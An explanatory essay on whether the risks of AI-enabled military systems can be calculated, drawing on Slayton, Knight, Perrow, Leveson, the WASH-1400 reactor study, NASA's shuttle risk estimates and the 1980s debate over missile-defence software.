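# Can the Risks of AI-Enabled Military Systems Be Calculated, or Are They Emergent?

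## Calculated risk and emergent risk

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, drawing conclusions or making predictions. Some of it guides weapons, but much of it consists of decision-support systems, which inform or recommend decisions that a person formally makes, such as which radar track to treat as hostile or which building to strike. When these systems go wrong, civilians can die, troops can fire on their own side, and a government can misread a rival's intentions. Engineers have tried for decades to estimate the probability of comparably serious hazards in reactors and airliners, but it is much less clear that anyone can do the same for military AI.

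A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as two aircraft on converging courses. A risk is the possibility of that harm, considering both its likelihood and its severity. A risk is quantified when data or a tested model supports the probability or frequency assigned to it, so a guess written as a percentage does not qualify.

### Slayton's argument

In its 2018 AI strategy, the US Department of Defense called for "a culture of experimentation and calculated risk taking". In *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the historian of technology Rebecca Slayton (2020) found almost nothing in the strategy about what those calculated risks might be. She argued that the risks of AI "cannot be reliably calculated", because they are emergent properties of complex information systems, but that history gives some guidance about which kinds to expect.

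Slayton's argument starts with the models that designers of an intelligent machine work from. Some are models of the world, which determine what data the machine learns from and what its algorithms do with the data. Others are models of use, which are assumptions about what the operators know, what they want and where they will be working. Designers write these assumptions into the machine, where they work somewhat like a film script, steering users without fully determining what they do. Machines, people, organisations and procedures together form a socio-technical system, and such systems often behave in ways that neither designers nor users intended. Models cannot adequately predict all the possible outcomes. Slayton therefore concludes that the risks arise from the "arbitrary complexity" of information systems and cannot be reliably calculated. She credits the phrase to the computer scientist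 Frederick Brooks in the endnotes to *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, the Texas National Security Review roundtable that first published the essay.

Slayton uses history to describe four kinds of risk, which differ in whether the faulty model concerns how the machine handles information or how people and machine work together, and in whether the fault is accidental or caused by an opponent. Models go out of date when circumstances change, as happened to the Patriot air-defence system in 1991, when it had to stop short-range missiles instead of aircraft. Opponents deceive machines by producing the signs the machines are built to detect, as the North Vietnamese did when they sent empty trucks past American sensors. Narrow scripts lead operators to pursue an immediate goal in ways that undermine a wider one, as when drone crews mistook armed wedding guests for fighters.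 Machines can also make people predictable, as when social media users like and follow by reflex, which makes them easier for someone with a network of bots to manipulate.

These examples show that such failures can happen, but they don't show how often, because they don't include a count of the times similar systems worked. This is consistent with Slayton's aim.

### What a calculation needs

A conventional engineering estimate starts with a list of the ways a system can fail. The analyst needs a failure rate for each one, from tests or service records, and the conditions of future use have to resemble those in which the data were collected. To combine the rates, usually with a diagram called a fault tree, the analyst also has to know whether and how the failures depend on each other.

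Failing to meet the last requirement can make the calculated risk far too low. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail on one demand in a hundred. The probability that both fail is P(A) × P(B given A). If the failures are independent, that is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a flooded basement, which stops both pumps at once, the joint probability is roughly 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, which is eleven times higher. An analyst can include the flooding in the calculation only if they know about it, and otherwise will report one in ten thousand.

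Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it has cost lives. The rocket boosters of the space shuttle Challenger had a primary rubber seal and a secondary one. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the failure of the primary seal caused the secondary to fail. The secondary seal also gave managers false confidence before the launch, because they believed the shuttle would survive cold weather even if the primary seal failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider habit in which organisations multiply small component probabilities, often taking the manufacturer's word for them and assuming proper maintenance, and then ignore the risk because the product is tiny. The paper says this creates "a false sense of control".

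A numerical risk estimate can therefore mean little. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation (dice) or from statistics (fire insurance). He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, generally because the situation is too nearly unique to group with others. Knight's "risk" corresponds to what this report calls quantified risk.

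Knight made two concessions that bear on Slayton's claim. First, people facing a unique decision still express their opinion as so many chances in so many, and act on it as they would on any other probability. We therefore can't infer from a planner's percentage whether a case involves measurable risk or true uncertainty. Second, he thought the line between the two was blurred. Even true uncertainties, he wrote, show some tendency towards regularity when grouped by almost any similarity. The group of past cases from which an analyst takes a frequency is called a reference class, and much of the disagreement about military AI is over whether a decent one exists.

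### Three claims inside the word "emergent"

An emergent property is a property of a whole system that arises from how its parts interact and that no part has alone. The engineers Assaad and Williams (2026) use a definition like this, borrowed from family sociology, in *Technology and tactics*. Kroll and colleagues call a property emergent if it can be described briefly at the level of the whole system but only in a needlessly complicated way at the level of components. They count safety as emergent, since accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

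Neither definition mentions surprise, and neither mentions numbers. Yet "the risk is emergent" often carries three separate claims at once:

- the hazard lies in interactions between parts and not in any one part;
- nobody foresaw it;
- nobody can give it a number.

Kroll and colleagues reviewed Chernobyl, Bhopal, Challenger and other disasters and reject the idea that they were freak interactions nobody could have foreseen. People inside the organisations had known of the hazards, but social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting on them. Hindsight makes warnings easy to find, especially in disasters that investigators have studied for decades, but the review still shows that an emergent hazard is not necessarily unforeseen.

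The first claim does not imply the third either. A single gas molecule has no pressure. Pressure comes from many molecules colliding with the walls of their container, and for a dilute gas it follows the formula p = NkT/V, where N is the number of molecules, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and V is the volume. A cheap gauge can measure it. A traffic jam is a closer analogy to an accident. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and some way back the cars stop, though nobody has crashed and every car works. The jam moves backwards along the road even though every driver in it is trying to go forwards. Sensors in the road can count such jams, and with a few years of data a road authority can calculate the share of weekday mornings on which one forms.

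The reverse is just as common, where a risk comes from a single component but cannot be meaningfully estimated. A seal made of a new material, for example, can cause harm only by cracking, so there are no interactions to study. But it has no service record, and twenty laboratory tests without a crack cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in a hundred from one in a million.

So where a hazard lies and whether it has a supportable number are separate questions, and together they give four boxes.

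| | Data or a tested model supports a number | Nothing yet supports a number |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard in one component** | A tyre of a type with years of service records | A seal made of a new material |
| **Hazard in interactions** | A traffic jam on a road with sensors | A new decision-support system in a war unlike its training data |

The table has no row or column for foresight, because designers could have foreseen, or failed to foresee, a hazard in any of its boxes. A case can also move from one column to another. The seal moves left after some years in service, and the tyre moves right if an army uses it in a desert.

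Slayton's argument has a gap. The jam is emergent and has a frequency, so emergence alone cannot explain why nobody can calculate the risks of AI. The premise that models cannot predict every outcome does not close the gap either. A fire insurer can calculate risk without predicting which house will burn, given thousands of similar houses and a record of how many burned. The argument also needs the premise that military AI has neither a set of similar cases to count nor a model that anyone has tested in similar conditions.

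That premise is plausible for many systems, and the best support for it comes from Slayton's own four kinds of risk. Models become outdated when conditions change. Deception makes estimation even harder, because an opponent chooses when and how to deceive. A sensor that gave two false alarms in a hundred last month may give sixty in a hundred next month, once somebody has worked out what triggers it. Narrow scripts leave the list of possible failures incomplete. When a drone crew misreads a wedding, the aircraft, camera and software may all have worked, so a tally of component failures would omit the event. Machine-made habits support the premise less directly, but people who all react alike tend to make mistakes at the same time, a dependence few analysts would think to include.

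The difference between calculated and emergent risk is a matter of degree. Software that forecasts spare-parts demand for a peacetime air base has stable conditions and no opponent, and an analyst could collect its track record over time. Slayton's claim is too broad if it covers every military use of AI, but it is much stronger for new systems facing a thinking enemy.

The other half of her claim, that history shows which kinds of risk to expect, can hold even where no frequency exists. Listing a kind of failure takes only one good example, but calculating its frequency also requires a count of the times when nothing happened. However, the four headings are so broad that almost any accident would fit under one of them after the fact. A more useful test is whether a designer could have used them beforehand to decide what to check.

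### Three accounts of accidents in complex systems

Researchers have argued about accidents of this sort since 1979, when the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania came close to a disastrous release of radiation. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow placed technologies on two scales, one from linear to complex interactions and the other from loose to tight coupling. In a complex system, small faults combine in unplanned sequences that operators may be unable to see. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes Perrow's definition of tight coupling: "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items". When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, a fault can spread before anyone has worked out what it is. At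 Three Mile Island, the operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit what they thought the plant could do.

Perrow concluded that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents whatever their owners do. He distrusted the usual remedy of adding safeguards, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped bring about the meltdown. He also argued that no organisation can fully provide both the freedom to improvise on the spot that complexity requires and the central control and drilled responses that tight coupling requires.

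Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, stresses that "normal" means inevitable given the system's character and implies nothing about how often accidents happen. An inevitable accident can still have a well-defined frequency, and it can be so rare that it doesn't matter in practice. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes" if the expected wait is longer than the system's working life. Perrow's theory therefore places hazards in the bottom row of the table but does not determine which column they belong in.

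Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others answered this argument by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high reliability organisations, which put safety first, worry constantly about failure, train continuously, and let the people closest to a problem decide what to do about it. If this is right, the accident rate depends on the organisation as much as on the machine, and a rate measured in one navy may not apply to another that has bought the same equipment.

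It may not even transfer to the same navy ten years later. Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues reconcile the two schools by considering how organisations change over time. A well-run organisation starts out with strict procedures and tight coordination. A good record then makes people complacent. They find quicker ways of working and gradually depart from the written rules, a process Scott Snook named practical drift. Nothing goes wrong until an emergency or a special mission demands tight coordination that the staff can no longer provide.

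UNIDIR doubts that high-reliability practices would work for autonomous weapons. Safety competes with other aims in any armed force. For example, a commander may prefer radio silence to keeping a link through which an operator could stop the weapon. The enemy is also trying to make things go wrong. And a culture of vigilance among operators helps less when the machine acts mostly out of their sight. UNIDIR wrote this in 2016 about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, so the last doubt applies less to software that only advises, because a person at least sees the recommendation.

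Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools started from mistaken premises. Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity makes accidents more likely, but object that Perrow rated whole industries and that his ratings do not match the accident record. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years and commercial flying is remarkably safe, while mining, which he rated low, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some ratings from accident frequencies, which would make the theory circular. Against the high reliability school, Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the handovers between them, and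 keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

The air traffic example is strong, but the nuclear example is weaker than it looks. If accidental detonations happened at a steady average of one a century, the chance of seeing none in sixty years would be about 55 per cent. Even at one every twenty years, it would be about 5 per cent. Sixty years without one therefore rules out little more than frequent accidents, which is a common problem when inferring safety from a short record of rare events.

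Leveson (2026) offers an alternative to both theories in *Safety-III*, treating safety as a problem of control. She defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Engineers identify the hazards that could lead to those losses, then design the whole system, including the roles of managers and regulators, to eliminate or control them. After an accident, investigators ask why the controls did not prevent it rather than look for a single root cause. Leveson also distinguishes safety from reliability. A gun that fires every time is reliable in both an empty desert and a crowded shopping centre, but it is safe only in the desert. She holds that most major accidents occur while the system is running with high reliability.

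Leveson's approach does not depend on probabilities, so it can be used where none are available, which makes it attractive for military AI. But a commander cannot learn from a list of controlled hazards whether the remaining risk is one in a hundred or one in a million, or which of two systems is safer to buy. She cites the fall in aviation accidents as evidence that system-wide design works, but aviation regulators also set numerical failure targets, so the record does not show which method caused the fall. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a rival to all these accounts, which focuses on how armed forces develop and buy software.

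### Complexity in AI decision support

Assaad and Williams apply this literature to AI using a hypothetical system that advises a government on whether to use force. One set of models monitors sensor networks for departures from peacetime activity, and another searches intelligence, press reports and transcripts for anything unusual. Together they produce a threat analysis. A third set uses it to suggest strategies, drawing partly on data that civilians collected and labelled in peacetime. As far as Assaad and Williams know, no government uses such a system for this decision, except indirectly through intelligence work, so they identify possible problems without measuring any.

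They find three kinds of complexity in it. Interactive and nonlinear complexity comes from the number of connected parts. An error in one part can cause errors in others, and the eventual effect may have no obvious relation to the cause. For instance, peacetime labels could lead the system to give the wrong location for an adversary's forces just before a war, and a leader could then order an unnecessary attack. Software complexity comes from models that learn and that work by statistical prediction. Users cannot easily see how the system produced an output, and they tend either to trust it too much or to ignore it. Dynamic complexity comes from speed and scale. Data reach the system with different delays, so a recommendation may combine data from several different times and not match the situation at any one of them.

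The scheme partly follows Leveson, who lists interactive, dynamic, decompositional and nonlinear complexity, according to Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014). The scheme adds software to these. An analyst can count a black box's errors without understanding it, provided somebody can establish the right answers afterwards, so it seems a mistake to cite software, as people most often do, as the reason AI's risks cannot be calculated. Assaad and Williams also note that the unpredictability has limits, because a system cannot do more than its function and capabilities allow. Someone applying Leveson's method could list the system's possible outputs and ask what would follow from each.

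Dynamic complexity makes a risk estimate even less reliable, because it makes past cases less like the next one. Assaad and Williams briefly mention a difficulty that also does this kind of damage to an estimate, which is that a realistic test of such a system may be impossible until a leader has made the decision and the consequences have arrived. Governments seldom decide whether to go to war, and each occasion differs from the last, which nearly matches Knight's description of uncertainty. A system that recommends targets, by contrast, may produce thousands of recommendations in a single campaign. An armed force that checked a random sample of them against what was on the ground could begin to estimate an error rate, at least for that campaign and that enemy.

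## Reactors and the Space Shuttle: estimates and the record

Counting errors is a good way to estimate a risk if some have occurred, but nuclear engineers in 1970 had none to count because no American commercial reactor had ever had a large release of radioactivity. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had polled experts on an accident that might kill 3,400 people and guessed that the probability was around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

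In 1972 the AEC set out to do better. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a team of 60 people for three years at a cost of about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the work in 1975, published the result that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call by its report number, WASH-1400. The study was the first full-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment, a method that combines the probabilities of component failures into the probability of an accident. If the risk of a complex system that has hardly ever failed can be calculated, this is the method for doing it.

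### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one thing going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and runs forward in time. At each safety system it splits into two branches, one where the system works and one where it doesn't. Each path ends in an outcome. To get the outcome's frequency, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the broken pipe by the probability of each branch along the path.

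The branch probabilities come from fault trees. The analyst starts with the failure of a whole system and works backwards through its possible causes, stopping at events with known rates, such as a pump or valve failing or a technician skipping a step. The causes are joined by AND gates and OR gates. At an AND gate, all the failures must occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. At an OR gate, any one failure is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

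In a hypothetical plant, a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million demands, and the core melts this way once in a billion years.

Suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both, like the flooded basement described earlier or a mechanic who fits the same wrong seal twice. By the earlier arithmetic, both pumps now fail about once in 20,000 demands (0.00005), fifty times as often as before. Then suppose that both pumps draw water through one valve, and that somebody leaves it shut after maintenance one time in 10,000. That goes through an OR gate and adds 0.0001, for a total of about 0.00015. The core now melts once in about 6.6 million years instead of once in a billion, although the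 failure rate of a single pump has not changed.

The example also shows how the method can help compare safety measures. A third pump would reduce the risk by almost nothing if the shared cause stops it as well, while an alarm on the valve could remove most of the risk. An analyst would reach that conclusion even if all the numbers were wrong by a factor of three.

Real plants are much harder to analyze. A reactor has perhaps billions of paths from first fault to end result, so analysts must choose a small set they think matters. Each branch also allows only two outcomes, whereas a valve can leak, and a fire can be small or large and burn for a minute or for hours.

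### What WASH-1400 estimated

Rasmussen's team put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors they expected the United States to have by about 1980. They said their probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, so the true rate per reactor might be anywhere between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000. They expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant. They calculated that an accident killing 1,000 people or more was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many in an American city.

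The team warned readers not to multiply the figure by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because those reactors would have different designs. They also conceded that nobody could prove they had found every accident sequence. But the executive summary led with the comparisons to meteorites and aeroplane crashes. *The Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 2011), a history on the agency's blog, describes how critics attacked the summary so fiercely that the NRC's commissioners disavowed it.

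The NRC had by then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and wanted the agency to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds, a factor of five, were "greatly understated". One member, Frank von Hippel, also doubted that anyone could use the method to show with confidence that the risk from something as complex as a reactor was well below the limit set by experience.

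The best example from Lewis and colleagues was a calculation about control rods, which shut a reactor down when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a trillion times. If all the rods fail in 1 per cent of the cases where one does, the figure is one in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these estimates, so they multiplied the two and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average of the two gives about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind", and I think most readers who follow the arithmetic will agree.

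One test failure did more to settle the question than either average. The shutdown system of an American-designed reactor in Germany had failed a routine test, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years of operation. If operators test monthly, a fault goes undiscovered for about two weeks on average. From the failure rate and this interval, the NRC's staff estimated the chance of failure at about six in 100,000 demands, four to five times the WASH-1400 figure.

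WASH-1400 did not identify fire as an important cause of accidents. In March 1975, while the team was finishing the study, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Builders had broken the rules on separating cables. After five and a half hours, the operators lost control of the last of eleven relief valves, and the only water still reaching the core came from a pump meant for another job. They repaired the valves in time. The team later added a calculation that put the chance of a core melt, given the fire, at one in 300.

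That calculation treated the failure of the last four valves as a matter of chance, but they failed because they had run out of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15 per cent chance of going 500 on the next. They added that the method can also overstate risk, since no fault tree accounted for the improvisation by which the operators at Browns Ferry saved the reactor.

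### Three Mile Island and the later record

In March 1979, six months after the review, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. The plant lost feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and the accident became serious when operators misread the state of the plant and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had ranked these kinds of events (unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human error) as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. According to the NRC, the accident restored the study's reputation.

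The Three Mile Island accident gave less support to the estimate by Rasmussen's team of how often a reactor core would melt. If American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, a rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years implies a 2 per cent chance that one would have happened. At one in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the team's range, the chance is about 10 per cent. One accident cannot refute either rate, but it fits the higher one better. The plant was also not one of the two that the team had analysed in detail before extending the results to 100 reactors.

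The longer record gives much the same result. Excluding smaller accidents and early experimental plants, five large power reactors have had core meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the rate is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. But a single tsunami knocked out the cooling at all three Fukushima reactors, so it may be fairer to count three accidents, or one per 6,700 or so reactor-years. Chernobyl's design was also very different from any in WASH-1400. American plants have had one meltdown in fewer than 5,000 reactor-years, while the number expected from the study's central estimate is about a quarter of one.

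The 1975 WASH-1400 estimate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five, though the American record does not rule out that it was right. That is a good result for a calculation about an event that had not yet happened. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the estimate was most likely twelve times too high. That now looks hard to defend, since it would put the chance of even one American core melt at about one in fifty. The same comparison found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, so the industry's analysts and the Lewis group agreed on this point.

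Later estimates draw on much more evidence, because analysts can use near misses as well as accidents. American reactor operators must report faults to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which screened 19,400 reports filed between 1969 and 1979 for a 1982 study. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the screening found 169 precursors, or events that could have led to core damage, of which 52 were significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

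In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that plant risk studies assumed ageing does no damage, although aged materials had killed four workers, and that pressure vessels cannot fail, although brittle steel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. It also argued that the studies assumed fewer worker errors than experience showed. These objections concern missing or mistaken inputs. They give good reason to distrust a particular estimate, but they do not show that a better one is impossible.

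### The Space Shuttle

NASA's best-known estimate for the shuttle did not come from a calculation of this kind. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while management put it at one in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

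A better estimate was easily available. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had looked up the history of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. Each shuttle had two such rockets. NASA officials treated the reliability they needed as an estimate, replying that the comparison did not apply because the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

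The estimates for the main engines were just as far apart. Engineers at the manufacturer gave a failure rate of one in 10,000 per mission, NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre gave one in 300, and management again gave one in 100,000. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of them in the second half. He guessed there would be at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission takes about 500 seconds, so the failure rate would be one in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the problems engineers already knew about.

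The managers relied heavily on past success. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. The erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so one safe flight was little evidence that the next would be safe.

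NASA had also been hostile to the method that might have exposed the problem. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at the agency: "Statistics don't count for anything." The managers' figure had no data or tested model behind it, so it is poor evidence that calculation fails on complex systems.

NASA's later figures were much closer to the truth. A contractor's study just after the accident put the risk at one in 78, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. A NASA official told the newspaper that the earlier estimate had been one in 10,000, which does not match Feynman's account but was still far too low. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied the agency's current risk model to 30 years of flights and found that the risk had hardly improved in the first 25. It then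 fell in steps, mainly after engineers had learned what to fix from the losses of Challenger and Columbia, and ended up almost ten times lower. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper's figures from NASA's retrospective study, which were one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger on the 25th and Columbia in 2003. The table compares those losses with the number each estimate implies.

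| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses, first 25 flights | Expected losses, all 135 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00025 | 0.001 |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Contractor's study, after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| NASA's retrospective study | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 2.6 | not comparable, as the risk later fell |
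| **Actual losses** | | **1** | **2** |

At the managers' rate, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is about one in a million. At the engineers' rate it is about 40 per cent. The retrospective figures imply about a one-in-four chance of losing one shuttle or none in the first 25 flights, so NASA may have been lucky to lose only one. The model behind these figures includes what engineers learned from both accidents, so nobody could have calculated one in nine in 1981. An estimate of one in 50 was possible then, and Ullian came close to it.

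### What a new military system lacks

These estimates improved with a record of failures and near misses, a design that stayed much the same while that record built up, and an honest treatment of causes that several failures can share. A newly fielded military AI system usually has little record of failures and near misses, and little stability in its design.

An AI-enabled military system, such as a targeting aid, may produce outputs quickly, but they only provide a record of failures if someone finds out which ones were wrong. Reactor operators must report faults, and engineers could examine the eroded seals when the shuttle's boosters were recovered. A force that bombs a building because of a wrong output may never learn of the mistake. Records from older systems can sometimes be used instead, as those from older rockets were for the shuttle, but only if the older systems fail in similar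 ways to the new one.

Stability is even harder to achieve. Rasmussen's team would not apply their figure to reactors 25 years newer, whereas a developer can retrain a model in weeks and the enemy can change its behaviour between updates. An armed force could freeze the software for a campaign and measure it, but known faults would then go unfixed.

A fault tree is also harder to use when a system's parts have not been tested separately. Feynman criticised NASA for designing the main engine as a whole instead of testing materials and parts first, which made it expensive to find out why a turbine blade had cracked. A large trained model is an extreme case because it has few internal parts with failure rates of their own. The fault tree has to treat the model as a single component, and the analyst must get its failure rate by testing the whole model.

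Shared causes are the exception, because an analyst can look for them before the system has any record. Ten command posts running the same model will all misread the same kind of image. A second model trained on the same data is a poor backup, and so is an officer who checks a recommendation against the outdated map it was based on. The models in Assaad and Williams's hypothetical system feed one another, so multiplying their separate error rates would repeat the mistake made with the pumps.

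Nobody knows what share of errors such a system and its checkers have in common. If a model and a reviewer each miss one error in 100, together they miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent and one in 100 if their mistakes are identical. For cases with this little data, Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to trace the accident sequences anyway and to give bounds instead of a single number. These bounds differ by a factor of 100, so a commander cannot use them to predict how often the pair will fail. They are still enough to show that giving the reviewer a separate source of information helps more than adding a second reviewer with the same source.

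## Missile-defence software: how much testing a number needs

In the 1980s, the United States was considering a defence against nuclear missiles that would depend on an enormous computer program. Computer scientists argued about how much anyone could learn from testing a whole system.

President Reagan called for this defence in March 1983, and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to research it. Satellites, radars and interceptors would detect a Soviet launch, tell warheads from decoys and destroy the warheads in flight. Most of the missiles would take about half an hour to arrive, which would leave people little time to direct the battle, so software would have to match weapons to targets.

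### Parnas's resignation

In 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of SDI convened a panel of computer scientists to advise it on the software. One member, David Parnas, had worked on real-time software for military aircraft for more than eight years. He resigned in June and sent eight short essays with his resignation letter. In the essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he left politics aside and argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the system.

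His argument starts with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Continuous functions describe most traditional machines, so a small change in input causes a small change in output. An engineer who has tested a beam under two loads can be fairly confident about the loads in between. Engineers can't be as confident about software, because changing one digit can send a program down a different path, and a large program has far more possible states than anyone can test. Computer hardware has many states too, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test one circuit exhaustively. Programs seldom have that repetitive structure.

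Missile-defence software would be harder to write than most software. Designers would have to write the program without knowing how Soviet warheads and decoys would behave, and the enemy could change some of that behaviour on the day of the attack. Nobody could predict which sensors, computers and communication links would survive the opening attack, or how much computing the battle would demand, yet the program would have to meet strict deadlines. It would also have to coordinate many weapons and sensors, most of which would run large programs that other teams kept changing.

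The usual way of making software reliable was not available either. Parnas wrote that programmers do not expect a program to be right first time. They test it, release it and correct the faults that turn up in use, and the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to do so. Nobody could test a missile-defence system realistically before the war, and there would be no time to repair it once the war began. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". Because this is a claim about evidence, it would hold even if the program happened to be perfect.

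*Computing for SDI*, a draft reply from July 1985, correctly objected that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. But the programs whose proofs Parnas had seen were all well under 500 lines. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons.

Parnas also expected little from AI, which in 1985 often meant rules of thumb collected from human experts. Programmers added a rule whenever the old rules got a case wrong, so nobody could predict when the program would fail next. Parnas also doubted that any experts could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

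### A system that engineers could test in parts

The rest of the panel, which called itself the Eastport Study Group, disagreed. *Summer Study 1985* (Eastport Study Group, 1985) concluded that the software could be built with technology that might exist within several years, if the designers chose the right structure for the whole system. The group criticised contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the controlling software as an accessory that made up less than five per cent of the cost.

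The contractors' designs tended to rely on a central database that tracked every object in the sky. The Eastport group proposed dividing the satellites into battle groups that could act largely on local information, while a central command kept overall control and a general picture of the battle. Some shots would be wasted, since two battle groups might fire at the same missile. But the Eastport group found that tight coordination to prevent this and to close gaps in coverage would improve performance by only about 20 per cent.

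The panel conceded that nobody could run a full-scale test short of war, but noted that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners assume that about 80 per cent of a large salvo would hit, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If battle groups were only loosely connected, planners could likewise infer how the whole defence would perform from tests of a few groups. Engineers could supplement those tests with simulations and with fake data fed through the deployed system.

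This was a good answer to part of Parnas's argument. It gives up some performance for looser coupling, a trade that Perrow's theory supports, and it makes tests of the parts more informative. But the inference is rough even for the missiles, since 16 hits in 20 is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. It is much weaker for software, because if all the battle groups run the same program, a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. Dividing the system into groups also does nothing to reveal which decoys the enemy will use.

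### The Office of Technology Assessment's judgement

Congress asked its technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment to study the question. Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group, both sat on the study's advisory panel. *SDI* (1988) found "a significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a fall to a tenth or less of expected performance, so a defence meant to stop 10,000 warheads would stop no more than 1,000.

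The office explained that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously, but gave no figure. The Los Angeles Times, in *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, made the stronger claim that the system "likely" would fail in this way. A one-in-ten chance of losing the country's only defence would be large enough to take seriously, but few people would call it likely. In Knight's terms, the office was giving an opinion, and it acknowledged that any estimate of the software's dependability would be largely subjective.

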